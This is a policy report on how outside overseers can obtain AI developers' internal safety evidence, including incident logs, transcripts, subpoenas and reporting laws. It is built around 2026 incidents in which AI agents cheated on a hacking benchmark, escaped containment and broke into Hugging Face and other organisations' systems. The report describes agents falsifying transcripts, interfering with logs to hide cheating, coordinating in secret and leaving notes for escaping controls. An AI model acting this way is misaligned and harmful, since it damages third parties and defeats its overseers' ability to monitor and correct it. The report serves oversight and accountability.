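# How outside overseers can get access to AI developers' internal safety evidence

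## What safety evidence AI developers hold and who asks to see it

Companies that develop large AI models test them, log the models' behavior and keep records of what goes wrong. Most of this material never leaves the company, so legislators and regulators who have to judge whether a model is dangerous depend on records that its developer created, stores and selects from. Branch (2026), writing for the consumer group Public Citizen in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident Demands Urgent Congressional Oversight*, complains that developers largely decide for themselves how to test their models, how to disclose incidents and what information reaches officials.

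In this report, "internal safety evidence" means what a developer knows about its models' dangers but has not published. An "overseer" is a legislator, committee, regulator or state attorney general who may want that evidence and does not answer to the developer.

### The incidents of July 2026

In July 2026, AI agents (models that act through software tools without step-by-step direction) escaped from a test environment at OpenAI. While trying to cheat on ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability, they reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July, and OpenAI (2026) acknowledged on 21 July that its models were responsible.

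Anthropic then disclosed that its own Claude models had entered the systems of three outside organisations. The company found the intrusions by searching 141,006 test runs, according to its report *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). Anthropic had told the models in its prompts that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration in the test environment of a contractor, Irregular, left the connection open. The earliest intrusion happened in April. Neither of the two victims that Anthropic had reached by 30 July had noticed the intrusion.

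The public account of the OpenAI case kept changing as more of the record came out. In July OpenAI wrote that its models had attacked Hugging Face to obtain the test's solutions. Two researchers from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and one from the safety group Redwood Research then studied the agents' records on OpenAI's premises. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) counted about 1,200 agents on an improvised message board, about 700 of which joined the attack. They judged that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the automated scorer worked, not to steal an answer key. In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI also revised the dates, tracing the first message to 12 May, and admitted that one of its teams had seen some of this activity late that month. OpenAI may not have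 pieced this together by its July statement, but nobody outside the company could have known whether it had.

### Six kinds of record

| Record | What it can show | What its release could expose |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation results (scores on tests of what a model can do or tends to do) | Dangerous abilities, and tasks that push a model towards cheating | Test answers; how useful the model would be to an attacker |
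| Transcripts (the record of one model run) | What the model did, and whether it recognised a limit before crossing it | Stolen credentials, personal data, unrepaired software flaws, training methods |
| Incident records (the file on an unauthorised or harmful event) | When staff noticed, whom they told, what they fixed | Victims' identities; weaknesses that remain open |
| Monitoring data (alerts and counts from automated checks) | How often misconduct occurs and how long it goes unnoticed | Blind spots that an attacker could use |
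| Internal risk assessments | The level of danger the company assigned and the safeguards it required | Unreleased capabilities and product plans |
| Minutes of release decisions | What the decision-makers knew, and which objections they overrode | Legal advice; the names of employees who objected |

Transcripts, which the congressional letters of 2026 call logs, sometimes include the model's written reasoning, and they show more directly than any other record whether a model understood its situation. In four runs, Anthropic's Opus 4.7 recognised that the company it was attacking was real and continued anyway. Another model, Mythos 5, reasoned that publishing a booby-trapped software package would be a real attack if the internet were real, then convinced itself again that it was in a simulation. A pass or fail mark would not have recorded any of this. But Opus 4.7 also extracted credentials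 and reached several hundred rows of the victim's production data in its runs, and Anthropic says it is withholding most of the transcripts to protect the affected organisations.

Some reasons for secrecy last longer than others. OpenAI's agents got online through a previously unknown flaw in Artifactory, a program that stores software packages. A transcript of that step would show others how to attack anyone running the unpatched version, so there is a clear case for withholding it until the vendor has issued a fix and its customers have installed it. After that, the case is weak. But a competitor could profit from a developer's training methods for years, so the developer can keep objecting to their release long after vendors have fixed the flaws in their software.

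More routine records, such as test scores and monitoring data, may do more to settle who was responsible. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had solved before the incident, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board during the incident were among those 198. The scores therefore already showed where the trouble would concentrate, though this was clear only in hindsight. When OpenAI reviewed monitoring data from a training run that contributed to the main model involved, it found agents probing the limits of their environment more and more often. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) highlighted the company's finding that training may have reinforced some of the behaviour behind the incident.

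Risk assessments and meeting minutes can help show what managers knew. Rep. Greg Casar's office (2026) asked OpenAI in a letter how it had classified the models under its own safety framework, when and by whom, and whether the safeguards required by that classification were in place before the test began. These records can also identify employees. Alabama's attorney general has demanded the name of everyone who raised a safety concern, according to The Next Web's *Alabama wants the name of everyone at OpenAI*. Those names would help an investigator find witnesses, but disclosing them might also make other employees more reluctant to object in writing.

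An incident leaves a record only if someone documents it. METR has pressed AI companies to log their agents' misbehaviour systematically and to investigate the worst cases in depth, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

### Four routes to a record

Any member of Congress can write to a company, but the letter isn't binding. Casar, a Texas Democrat, and his colleagues sent OpenAI 23 questions in August 2026 and asked it to publish the logs. Members of the majority write letters too. House Homeland Security Committee Democrats' *Ogles and Ramirez Request Briefing from OpenAI Following Serious AI Security Incident* (2026) records that Andy Ogles, the Republican chair of a cybersecurity subcommittee, joined its senior Democrat in asking for a briefing. Some letters warn of legal penalties for losing records, which may keep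 the records from being destroyed but doesn't give anyone access to them. The Iowa Attorney General's Office (2026), writing with fourteen other states, asked OpenAI to preserve eleven classes of material, including everything on the July intrusion and internal complaints about safeguards. It warned that failing to preserve them could bring sanctions for the loss of evidence if a lawsuit followed.

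A subpoena is a legally binding order to produce documents or testify. Covington's *Congressional Investigations and the Rules of the 119th Congress* (2025), a law firm's guide, describes two ways to authorise one in the House of Representatives. A committee or subcommittee can vote for it with a majority of its members present, or the committee can delegate the power to its chair, as most have done. The Congressional Research Service's *A Survey of House and Senate Committee Rules on Subpoenas* (2017) found that many House committees that had delegated the power required the chair only to consult or notify the ranking minority member, the senior member of the smaller party. Most Senate committees gave the power to the chair and the ranking minority member together.

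A member of the minority party usually cannot issue a subpoena. In the House, the minority does not chair committees and cannot win a committee vote unless some majority members vote with it. In most Senate committees, its senior member shares in the decision but cannot act alone. This is why Rep. Greg Casar's office (2026) had to ask House Speaker Mike Johnson to schedule hearings with the heads of the AI companies.

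Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November 2026 and take control on 3 January 2027. In *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda*, Hendrix and Jackson (2026) track lawmakers' plans for investigations, and AI companies are among the subjects they cover. The law firm Morrison Foerster, in *What a Democratic Congress Means for Oversight in 2027* (2026), tells its clients to expect subpoenas early in 2027, once committees have adopted their rules. The firm adds that enforcement is difficult and that the preferred way to resolve a dispute is accommodation, a negotiated compromise between the body demanding records and the body holding them.

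Regulators and state attorneys general rely on statutory powers. California's SB 53, which became law in September 2025, requires certain developers to report critical safety incidents to the state and to share assessments of catastrophic risk, according to Fortune's *A 3-person policy non-profit that worked on California's AI safety law* (2025). One advantage of a standing duty to report over a demand is that officials don't have to know beforehand what to ask for.

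Alabama has used an older power, the subpoena. The Alabama Attorney General's Office (2026) announced one to OpenAI on 24 August. Two of its sixteen requests go beyond Hugging Face and cover every comparable incident. The Next Web noted that the subpoena's only stated legal basis is a section of the state's code on deceptive trade practices, so OpenAI could well argue that some requests have little to do with deceiving consumers. California's attorney general has also subpoenaed OpenAI, according to CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*. In Europe, the European Commission has had the power since 2 August 2026 to order a developer to pull a general-purpose model from sale in the EU, as The Next Web (2026) reported. The risk of losing that market gives developers a strong reason to answer questions.

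Outside evaluators work under contract with the developer. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) includes excerpts from its agreements with the specialists who test its models before release. These evaluators sign non-disclosure agreements and must get OpenAI's written approval before publishing. Under the excerpted terms, the evaluator's own work product is confidential, as are the outputs of unreleased models and the terms of the agreement. One set of terms ends the duty of confidentiality after two years, except for trade secrets. It also permits disclosures required by law or court order, provided the evaluator tries to limit them and lets OpenAI take part in the proceedings. Such a contract can slow an overseer who seeks the evidence from the evaluator instead of the developer, but it does not rule out getting the evidence that way.

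In the summer of 2026, outside overseers got the most records through voluntary access. OpenAI invited in investigators from METR and Redwood, who received more than a thousand unredacted transcripts, while the members of Congress who wrote letters received none.

### How access fails

The simplest way a request for safety evidence fails is that the developer refuses it. *Casar Responds to OpenAI, Anthropic, Demands Greater Transparency About Major Security Lapses* (2026), from Rep. Greg Casar's office, reports that both companies sent him partial answers and withheld the logs.

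A developer can also cooperate fully with an investigation whose scope (the dates, models and questions it may cover) leaves out what matters. OpenAI limited the METR and Redwood team's investigation to the period from 26 June to 13 July. This excluded the first messages in May and the agents' later takeover of one of OpenAI's computing clusters, which came to light on 19 July. OpenAI's handling of the incident was also out of scope, so the investigators could describe what the agents did but not why the warning signs had failed to reach the people in charge.

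Redaction, the removal of parts of a document before others see it, is harder to assess because readers cannot judge the importance of what is missing. Wijk and colleagues quoted over 100 passages of raw model reasoning in their private report to OpenAI. Citing intellectual property, the company allowed 30 of them in the public version, and Wijk and colleagues paraphrased some of the others. They also secured a statement at the top, which most redacted documents lack, that OpenAI had removed nothing else important to their conclusions except where they noted it.

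A developer can delay access to evidence without refusing it. Anthropic promised to release one lightly redacted transcript within a week of its July disclosure and the others once it was able to, but gave no date for those. There may be a good reason for the delay, but evidence that arrives after a model's release cannot inform the decision to release it.

Even the developer's own records can be incomplete or unreliable. The datasets that OpenAI supplied lacked a small fraction of the agents' communication, and the investigators found that agents had falsified small parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts they evaluated. Three people had six days to review some 1,300 very long transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files, so they handed much of the reading to AI agents. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* reported that one of those agents had taken part in the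 hack. Cotra said the team did not believe it had deceived them but could not confirm this.

The last failure is a leak by the overseer. A legislator or aide who leaks a transcript may give an attacker a working method, or expose the private data of a company that has already been broken into once. The question of leaks did not arise with Casar's letter, because it asked OpenAI to release the logs to everyone. A committee that offered to keep the logs confidential would have to persuade the developer that it could.

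Proposals for better access differ in which of these failures they mainly aim to prevent. Some advocates want laws that give overseers a right to the evidence without the developer's consent. Others would rely on embedded evaluators, outside specialists who work inside a developer's offices or systems under an agreement with it and report what they find. Some would disclose everything to a few legislators with security clearances. This approach is modeled on the Gang of Eight, the eight congressional leaders who may be told about the most sensitive US covert actions in place of the full intelligence committees. Those who worry most about leaks would let overseers see only what a particular question requires.

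## How OpenAI and Anthropic answered requests for incident logs in 2026

Congress asked for little at first. In a letter to OpenAI on 31 July, Andy Ogles and Delia Ramirez requested only a briefing and set no deadline (House Homeland Security Committee Democrats, 2026). Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was already meeting senators about the company's upcoming models, as Rozen (2026) reported on 29 July in *OpenAI's Sam Altman discusses rogue agent and new AI models*.

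### The letters of 10 August

Ten days after the Ogles letter, Greg Casar and his colleagues asked for much more from both OpenAI and Anthropic. They wanted each company to publish its incident logs and answer a list of questions by 24 August. The Star's *US House Democrats press Anthropic, OpenAI about rogue AI agents* (2026) reported 29 signatories on the letter to OpenAI and 22 on the one to Anthropic. All were Democrats, who were then in the minority.

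The letter from the Office of Rep. Greg Casar (2026) included 23 questions to OpenAI. Some were about the Hugging Face attack, such as when the agents reached the internet and which models took part. The lawmakers also asked more broadly how many times in the past year a model in use inside the company had acted outside its authorised limits, and how many of those events OpenAI had disclosed to a government body, an affected company or the public. Another question concerned a Reuters report that an agent had left notes explaining how other agents could free themselves from OpenAI's controls.

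The letter to Anthropic, also from the Office of Rep. Greg Casar (2026), had 17 questions. Most paralleled those sent to OpenAI, but one challenged the company's diagnosis. Anthropic had classed its incidents as operational failures rather than failures of alignment (getting a model to act as its developers intend), arguing that the models wrongly believed their internet access was simulated. The published evidence for that belief seemed to be what the models had written in their transcripts. The lawmakers pointed out that Anthropic's own research had found such written reasoning often omits what drives a model's behaviour. They asked whether the company had tested the belief in some other way, for example by examining the models' internal activity or rerunning the tests with details changed. An outsider would need the logs to check the answer.

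### What the companies answered

Anthropic replied on the day of the deadline. OpenAI replied a week late, on 31 August, five days after publishing a 38-page technical report, according to MLex's *OpenAI issues technical report on Hugging Face hack* (2026). In a second letter to OpenAI, Casar (2026) said the reply pointed him to material that was already public: a talk at the Black Hat security conference, OpenAI's own post of 26 August, the METR and Redwood investigation, and technical reports from Hugging Face and JFrog, which makes Artifactory.

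Casar wrote back to both companies on 2 September and called their replies insufficient. He told Anthropic that it had failed to fully answer a majority of the questions (Casar, 2026). The table sorts the main questions based on his two letters and what the companies had published by then.

| Question | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| When did the incidents happen, and when did the company notice? | Answered, mostly through the report of 26 August | Partly answered: gave key dates, but Casar still wanted a complete timeline |
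| What were the models told to do, and how did they reason? | Partly answered: public reports describe the prompt and scoring without releasing them | Partly answered: quoted or described some reasoning |
| How often did models reach the internet without permission? | Partly answered: mentioned earlier activity in May and June, gave no count | Not asked in this form |
| How often did internally deployed models exceed their limits in the past year, and whom did the company tell? | Unanswered | Unanswered |
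| Did the company share information about this incident with any government agency? | Unanswered: named none | Partly answered: incomplete account of its rules for reporting incidents |
| Has the company now found every unauthorised action? | Unanswered | Partly answered: searched 141,006 runs, did not say that the three incidents were the only ones |
| Did anything besides the transcripts show what the models believed? | Not asked | Partly answered: described follow-up experiments, gave little about the results |
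| How did the company rate the models' danger before the test? | Unanswered | Not asked |
| What happened in earlier tests where monitoring was reportedly disconnected? | Unanswered | Not asked |
| Will the company guarantee no repeat, and hold off on self-improving AI until it can? | Unanswered | Unanswered |

Casar's grades deserve some caution because he was unhappy with the replies. He introduced each list with the word "include", so a question missing from it may still lack a full answer. He was also a little unfair to Anthropic. He faulted the company for not saying which dates, models and types of test its 141,006 runs covered, though the August letter had not asked for that. The original question 4 had asked only whether anyone had warned the company of the risk, but he restated it as whether anyone at Anthropic or its contractor Irregular had noticed odd network traffic before 23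 July. Both are sensible follow-ups, but Anthropic had not yet had a chance to answer them.

OpenAI had already disclosed a good deal by this point, including some damaging facts. Its agents got through its internet boundary on 26 May. Its security systems flagged suspicious activity on 27 June and again on 5 July, but the evaluations continued both times. The Next Web's *A Republican senator is now investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident*, citing the company's report, adds that the agents gained administrative access on 26 June and found and used Hugging Face credentials between 10 and 12 July, and that OpenAI's security staff noticed on 19 July. The company's report also identified the main actor as IM1, a research model used only inside OpenAI.

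Anthropic told Casar that its earliest incident went undetected for about three months and that it began reviewing transcripts on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's disclosure. It also assured him that the safeguards on its public models would have prevented the behaviour. Casar objected that nobody outside Anthropic could evaluate this claim without the logs. His objection was reasonable, but the logs alone might not have been enough, because the models involved ran without those safeguards. Someone would have to rerun the tests with the safeguards on.

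Some of the unanswered questions are more revealing than others. A careful company could hardly promise that no such incident would happen again, so not answering that question means little. The missing yearly count is harder to judge. The search that found Anthropic's three intrusions covered only its cybersecurity evaluations, and counting every breach of limits across a year of internal use may well take longer than two weeks. But the last question in both letters was what the company still did not know, and either company could have answered that it had no count. OpenAI's failure to say whether it had told any government agency about the Hugging Face incident is harder to excuse, because its lawyers presumably knew the answer.

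It is also unclear how much the letters achieved. OpenAI had started its investigation for its own reasons and would probably have published a report even if Casar had never written. Anthropic announced on 31 August, a week after its reply, that it would work with METR on an independent review. Pressure from Congress may have contributed, but so may the example OpenAI had just set. Casar used that example when he asked Anthropic whether, and by what date, it would publish a report of comparable depth with METR's findings in full.

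### Public release and confidential inspection

Neither company released the logs. In his September letters, Casar doesn't mention any reason they gave him, but elsewhere Anthropic had cited the need to protect the victims, and OpenAI had cited intellectual property when it limited quotation from its models' reasoning.

These are much better reasons for not publishing a log than for not showing it to anyone. Publishing a victim's stolen credentials would be far more dangerous than letting two congressional aides read them in a locked room. OpenAI had already let outside investigators read unredacted transcripts, so it evidently considered the risk acceptable for some outside readers. Casar had asked for public release, the most demanding form of access, so we can't tell from the refusals whether either company would have let him or a committee inspect the logs in confidence. Casar might reply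 that confidential inspection would not serve the purpose of his request, since he and his colleagues had written that the American people, as well as Congress, needed to know what happened. He also told OpenAI that six days of supervised access for "hand-picked investigators" was no substitute for public release.

Senator Chris Van Hollen, a Maryland Democrat, made a request that comes closer to testing confidential access. On 10 September he called on Altman to give federal cybersecurity agencies immediate access to information that would let them assess the safety of OpenAI's models. ABC News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup* (2026) reports that a company spokesperson responded to the senators who wrote that day by saying OpenAI had conducted an extensive investigation and published a detailed report. The press statement does not address Van Hollen's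 request, but OpenAI may have given him or the agencies a different answer in private. It is also unclear whether Ogles and Ramirez received the briefing they wanted, which a company could have given without handing over any records.

### Two Senate inquiries

By September, outside researchers had found evidence that went beyond OpenAI's account. They discovered nearly 20,000 posts on an abandoned German website from agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's and had used the site for weeks to communicate. On 9 September Senator Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, cited the discovery in a letter to OpenAI with seven questions to answer by 24 September. Blumenthal (2026) asked for a list of every incident in which OpenAI's agents had escaped containment and acted without authorisation, and of every website they had used to coordinate. He also asked whether the company had refused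 METR and Redwood anything they requested, when the safety committee that advises its board had learned of the breaches, and whether the company had rejected any of the committee's recommendations. Casar had not asked about the committee, and the answer could show whether OpenAI's internal overseers were better informed than outside ones.

Blumenthal relied partly on newspaper reports, which led to an error. Citing The New York Times, he wrote that the investigators had received data on only one week of the operation, when they had covered more than two. His complaint about limited scope was sound, but an error like that lets a company correct the mistake instead of answering a harder question.

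Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, opened an inquiry at almost the same time. His letter carried more weight than one from an individual member because he chaired a Senate subcommittee on disaster management. The letter, dated 9 September, set a deadline of 1 October for documents and answers to 16 questions, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI faces US Senate probe into Hugging Face hack*. Hawley complained that OpenAI had "redacted many important details" and had been reckless to continue testing after it detected rogue behaviour. CyberScoop's *Hawley probes OpenAI over Hugging Face breach* adds that he sought internal communications and the reasoning behind the leadership's decisions. The August disclosures had revealed less about these records than about any others. The Next Web observed that OpenAI had already published much of what happened, and that the useful questions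 were now why the evaluations restarted on 8 July, who authorised the restart, and what became of the warning in late May.

Hawley held a hearing on 30 September, the day before his deadline. He said he had invited Altman, who declined (Liu, 2026, *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*). Altman had met senators in July to talk about new models, but he could refuse to be questioned in public because the invitation was not binding.

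The senators instead heard about the incident from Chris Painter, METR's president. He testified that OpenAI had launched about 10,000 agents during the evaluation, and that agents spent days trying to conceal their cheating, including by interfering with logs. He described the attack on Hugging Face as an offshoot of the larger effort to cheat. Painter could give this detailed and useful testimony because OpenAI had let METR's researchers investigate, but the subcommittee was relying on evidence from an investigation whose limits the company had set. Andy Kim of New Jersey, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, worried that many incidents involving AI agents might never become public.

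Another witness, the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, urged Congress to make disclosure of incident logs mandatory, according to LaCasse's 2 October report, *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability*. The report came out the day after Hawley's deadline and mentions neither documents from OpenAI nor a subpoena. OpenAI may have sent something later or without announcing it. Hawley held a public hearing without OpenAI present, and the most substantial evidence he heard there came from a third party.

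### The state attorneys general

In their preservation letter of 3 August, the Iowa Attorney General's Office and fourteen others also told OpenAI to stop evaluations that prompt its models to attempt advanced hacking until it could show it could run them safely. They also told OpenAI to make sure that no employee suffered for protected whistleblowing.

The letter alone produced no documents, but Alabama, which had signed it, issued a subpoena seventeen days later. Several of the subpoena's sixteen requests repeat the letter almost word for word, including those about ExploitGym, logins that models found exposed online, and notes that agents left for later versions of themselves. OpenAI therefore already had notice to preserve much of what Alabama was ordering it to produce.

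The Alabama Attorney General's *Subpoena Duces Tecum #26-0007* (2026) shows what legal force adds to a request. It gave OpenAI until 14 September to respond. If the company has no documents that fit a request, it must say so. For each document it withholds as privileged, it must give the date, author, recipients and subject, and state the legal basis for withholding it. If a document no longer exists, it must explain who destroyed it, when and why. Someone at the company must then swear that the search was complete and that OpenAI withheld only the privileged documents it listed.

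None of this applied to Casar's letters. When OpenAI skipped a question, Casar had to find the gap himself by checking the reply against his list, and he could not tell whether the company had no answer or preferred not to give one. Alabama's terms require the company to document the gaps, and a false account would carry legal risk. But the subpoena calls for all documents relating to the July intrusion and defines "relating to" as relevant "in any way", which makes it easy for OpenAI to object that the demand is too broad and negotiate it down. The public record doesn't show what the company handed over by 14 September.

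The incidents prompted subpoenas from both Alabama and California. Another state investigation had begun before anyone outside OpenAI knew of the attack, so it was not a response to it. According to Reuters' *OpenAI under investigation by group of state attorneys general, source says* (2026), New York's attorney general served the subpoena in that investigation on 12 June on behalf of a coalition, and it mainly concerned advertising, user engagement and the handling of consumer and health data.

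Private litigants may eventually obtain some of the same records. On 29 September, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology sued OpenAI in a California court over the Hugging Face intrusion, Liu reports. The group wants a court order barring the company and its agents from entering other people's systems without permission. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit". If the court lets the suit proceed, the group could request internal documents, although the court might well keep them from the public.

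### Incidents that surfaced later

A breach in Australia gave some idea of what the August replies had left out. In June, an OpenAI agent had breached a data portal of Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026) reports that the Australian government did not learn of it until September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

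On 10 August, Casar asked OpenAI whether its agents had affected any other organisations, and how many breaches of their limits it had disclosed to governments. The company replied on 31 August without giving him a count. It may have known about the Medicare breach by then and left it out, which would be a serious failure of candour. Or it may not have found the breach yet, in which case even a completely honest reply would have missed an intrusion into a government's own system more than two months after it happened. A subpoena would not have helped in that case, since a company can't produce a record of something it has not noticed.

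By 16 October OpenAI had published 19 cases of misbehaviour by its agents, most of them from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026). The list partly answered Blumenthal, about three weeks after his deadline, and Casar, about two months after his first letter. Most of the events had already happened when Casar asked about them. OpenAI deserves some credit for publishing the whole list, since no law appears to have required it to. But the company chose which cases to publish and when, and readers can't treat 19 as the yearly count Casar requested unless they know how much of its activity the company searched and what it decided to include.

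### Who can issue subpoenas from January 2027

After winning the House in November's election, Democrats will chair its committees from 3 January. Joining the majority does not by itself give Rep. Greg Casar the power to issue subpoenas. His office lists him as a member of the House's main oversight committee in the outgoing Congress, and a Democratic chair there could put his unanswered questions into a subpoena without a Republican vote if the new committee again delegates that power to its chair.

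The Senate is less straightforward. Hawley will lose his chairmanship, and Kim would ordinarily be the Democrat in line for it. But he would probably need the senior Republican's agreement or a committee vote. Democrats will have the majority for a vote, but they may not need it, because Hawley and Blumenthal were asking OpenAI for much the same things in September. Hawley has since announced a bill with another Democrat, Chris Murphy, to make developers liable when their agents hack someone.

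A committee with subpoena power could also order a company to bring its logs to a closed session instead of publishing them. The company could then no longer refuse on the grounds that publication would be dangerous. It would still have other objections, such as protecting trade secrets, and the committee would have to show that it could keep the logs confidential.

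## The case for a legal right to the evidence

Greg Casar had no power to make OpenAI or Anthropic hand over their logs, and neither company did. Supporters of a legal right to the evidence expect this to keep happening as long as access depends on a developer's consent. A company that is free to refuse can share reassuring records and withhold damaging ones, so it will tend to refuse when overseers most need access.

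Public Citizen's *Congress Must Investigate the OpenAI–Hugging Face Security Incident* (2026), an open letter that more than 40 organisations signed on 31 July, notes that OpenAI built the test environment, set the models' objectives and controlled the safeguards. The signatories doubted that a new industry alliance on AI security would help, since a voluntary body can't compel anyone to take part. They wanted "safeguards grounded in law, not promises grounded in goodwill".

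On 23 July, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act with four colleagues from both parties. One of them, Erin Houchin of Indiana, called the escape of OpenAI's models "exactly the kind of incident that shouldn't stay behind closed doors" (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley had gone further in September 2025, before the escape. They introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which would bar a developer from releasing an advanced model if the developer refused to give the government what it needed for testing.

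The events of 2026 support the argument only in part, since OpenAI volunteered a good deal of information that embarrassed it. Silence can hurt a company because outsiders may assume the worst. But silence is incriminating only if it has no innocent explanation, and developers have several, such as protecting victims and trade secrets. A legal duty makes those explanations matter less, because the company has to give the record to an official first and can argue about publication afterwards.

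### What each law or bill grants

| Law or bill | Who gets the evidence | Which records | Deadline | Penalty | Who else may see it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act (Commission can enforce these duties since August 2026) | European Commission, through its AI Office | Reports of serious incidents; any information needed to check compliance; access to the model, including source code | Incidents "without undue delay"; requests by the date the Commission sets | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | National authorities, under a duty of confidentiality |
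| California's SB 53 (in force since January 2026) | Governor's Office of Emergency Services | Short incident reports; summaries of risk assessments on internal use of models | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger; summaries every three months by default | Up to $1 million per violation | Legislature, governor, federal government and other state agencies, if the office passes reports on |
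| New York's RAISE Act (takes effect January 2027) | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Incident reports | 72 hours | Up to $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | The public, through the office's annual reports |
| FRONTIER Act (House bill) | New Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security | Incident reports; summaries of internal-use risk; for the largest developers, unredacted audit reports and supporting materials | 72 hours; summaries every three months by default; audit reports at least every six months | Up to $1 million per violation per day | US Attorney General; state attorneys general who opt in; Congress, as anonymised totals |
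| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (Senate bill) | Secretary of Energy | Code, training data, model weights and other information needed for testing | On request | At least $1 million per day | Congress, as recommendations for permanent oversight |

The Commission has the broadest powers of any existing body. Under Article 91 of the AI Act, it can ask the developer of a general-purpose model for any information it needs to check compliance, which could well include transcripts. The request must state its purpose and set a deadline, and the company risks a fine if it doesn't answer or if its answer is incomplete or misleading. If the answer is not enough to check compliance, or the Commission is investigating a risk to the Union as a whole, Article 92 lets the AI Office test the model itself and bring in independent experts. Article 78 obliges officials to protect trade secrets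 and to request only what is strictly necessary.

California's SB 53 requires much less. An incident report must give only the date, the reason the event qualifies, a short plain description, and whether the event involved internal use of the model. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* presents SB 53 as a way to begin with structured transparency and build the evidence for later regulation, so the limited requirements were probably deliberate. The penalties are also smaller: a company with $10 billion in annual revenue could be fined $300 million in Europe, but $1 million for a violation in California.

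The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill, sorts developers into tiers. Anyone who trains a model with more than 10^26 computing operations must report critical safety incidents. Developers with over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years must also send the quarterly summaries and hire an independent auditor each year. Developers with over $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending must retain a licensed "independent verification organization", a private auditor with a right of access to unredacted records, staff and systems. This auditor sends its reports to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time, so the developer cannot edit them first. It must also describe any material limit on its scope or access, so such a report would have had to include OpenAI's restrictions on the METR and Redwood team.

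The Senate bill from Hawley and Blumenthal is mainly about testing models. It would give the Secretary of Energy the most sensitive material a developer owns, including the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), but it would not require developers to report incidents.

CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison that runs to June 2026, found that the most demanding state bills had failed, while those resembling existing industry practice had become law. A law that mostly requires what companies were already doing may not make them disclose much that they would rather keep private.

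### The July incident under each regime

OpenAI's security systems raised an alert on 27 June, but its security staff did not notice the intrusion until 19 July. What an official would have received, and when, depends on whether the incident fits the law's definition and which of these dates starts the reporting period.

California law may not have required OpenAI to report the incident. SB 53 counts a loss of control only if it causes death or bodily injury, and nobody was hurt. The law also requires a report if a model deceives its developer to subvert its controls, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The agents' interference with logs might qualify, since ExploitGym was designed to test hacking rather than deceit. OpenAI may therefore have owed the Office of Emergency Services a short statement by 3 August, fifteen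 days after its security staff noticed the incident. But OpenAI could have argued that the risk of catastrophe was no higher than before. The state would then have had to wait for the next quarterly summary, which might not have mentioned the incident.

New York's law was not yet in force. Its 72-hour limit would have moved the date forward to 22 July, but amendments in 2026 made the law similar to California's, so OpenAI could probably have made the same argument.

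The FRONTIER Act drops the injury requirement. Any loss of control of a large enough model would count, including a model that a company uses only internally, although the bill doesn't define "loss of control". The developer would have to report within 72 hours of learning enough to reasonably believe that an incident had occurred. If OpenAI reached that point on 19 July, the Under Secretary would have had a report by 22 July, a day after OpenAI disclosed the incident publicly. If the alert of 27 June was enough, the report was due by 30 June, ten days before agents began to use the Hugging Face credentials. Depending on how OpenAI's staff interpreted the alert, the government could have received a warning before the attack or a report that added nothing new.

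OpenAI has since said that its responders pause an agent's activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that an alert is a false positive (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI tells House Democrats it is building automated shutdown capability*). A regulator could reasonably start the clock for any alert not shown to be a false positive in that time, which could make the starting point clearer.

The first report to the Under Secretary could still contain little detail. The bill requires the date, the reason the incident qualifies and whether the incident involved internal use, and leaves the rest to later regulations. Transcripts would take longer to obtain. The Under Secretary could order OpenAI to undergo a special assessment, for which the bill sets no deadline, and its licensed auditor could read the unredacted logs. The Under Secretary and the Attorney General could then ask for the full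 report and its "supporting materials", which would presumably include any transcripts the auditor had relied on.

Anthropic's incidents might have fallen outside even this broader definition. The company classed them as operational failures, so it could say that it had misconfigured a test and had never lost control of a model. Under the FRONTIER Act, Anthropic would be the first to decide whether to file.

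In July, European law required developers to report serious incidents, though the Commission could not yet fine them for failing to. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, which OpenAI and Anthropic have signed, allows five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, so the deadline counted from 19 July was 24 July. But lawyers disagree about whether the duty applied. DLA Piper (2025) quotes the Act's definition of a serious incident, which covers death or serious harm to health, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of laws protecting fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. A break-in that exposes data and credentials is hard to fit into any of these categories.

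The reporting duty also has a gap for unreleased models. It begins once a developer places a model on the market, as The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* explains, and OpenAI never released the research model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face attack. In *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, Herbosch (2026) argues that this incident was reportable anyway but that future ones may not be. The gap seems to me a serious flaw in a law about dangerous models, because developers run their most capable models internally before they sell them.

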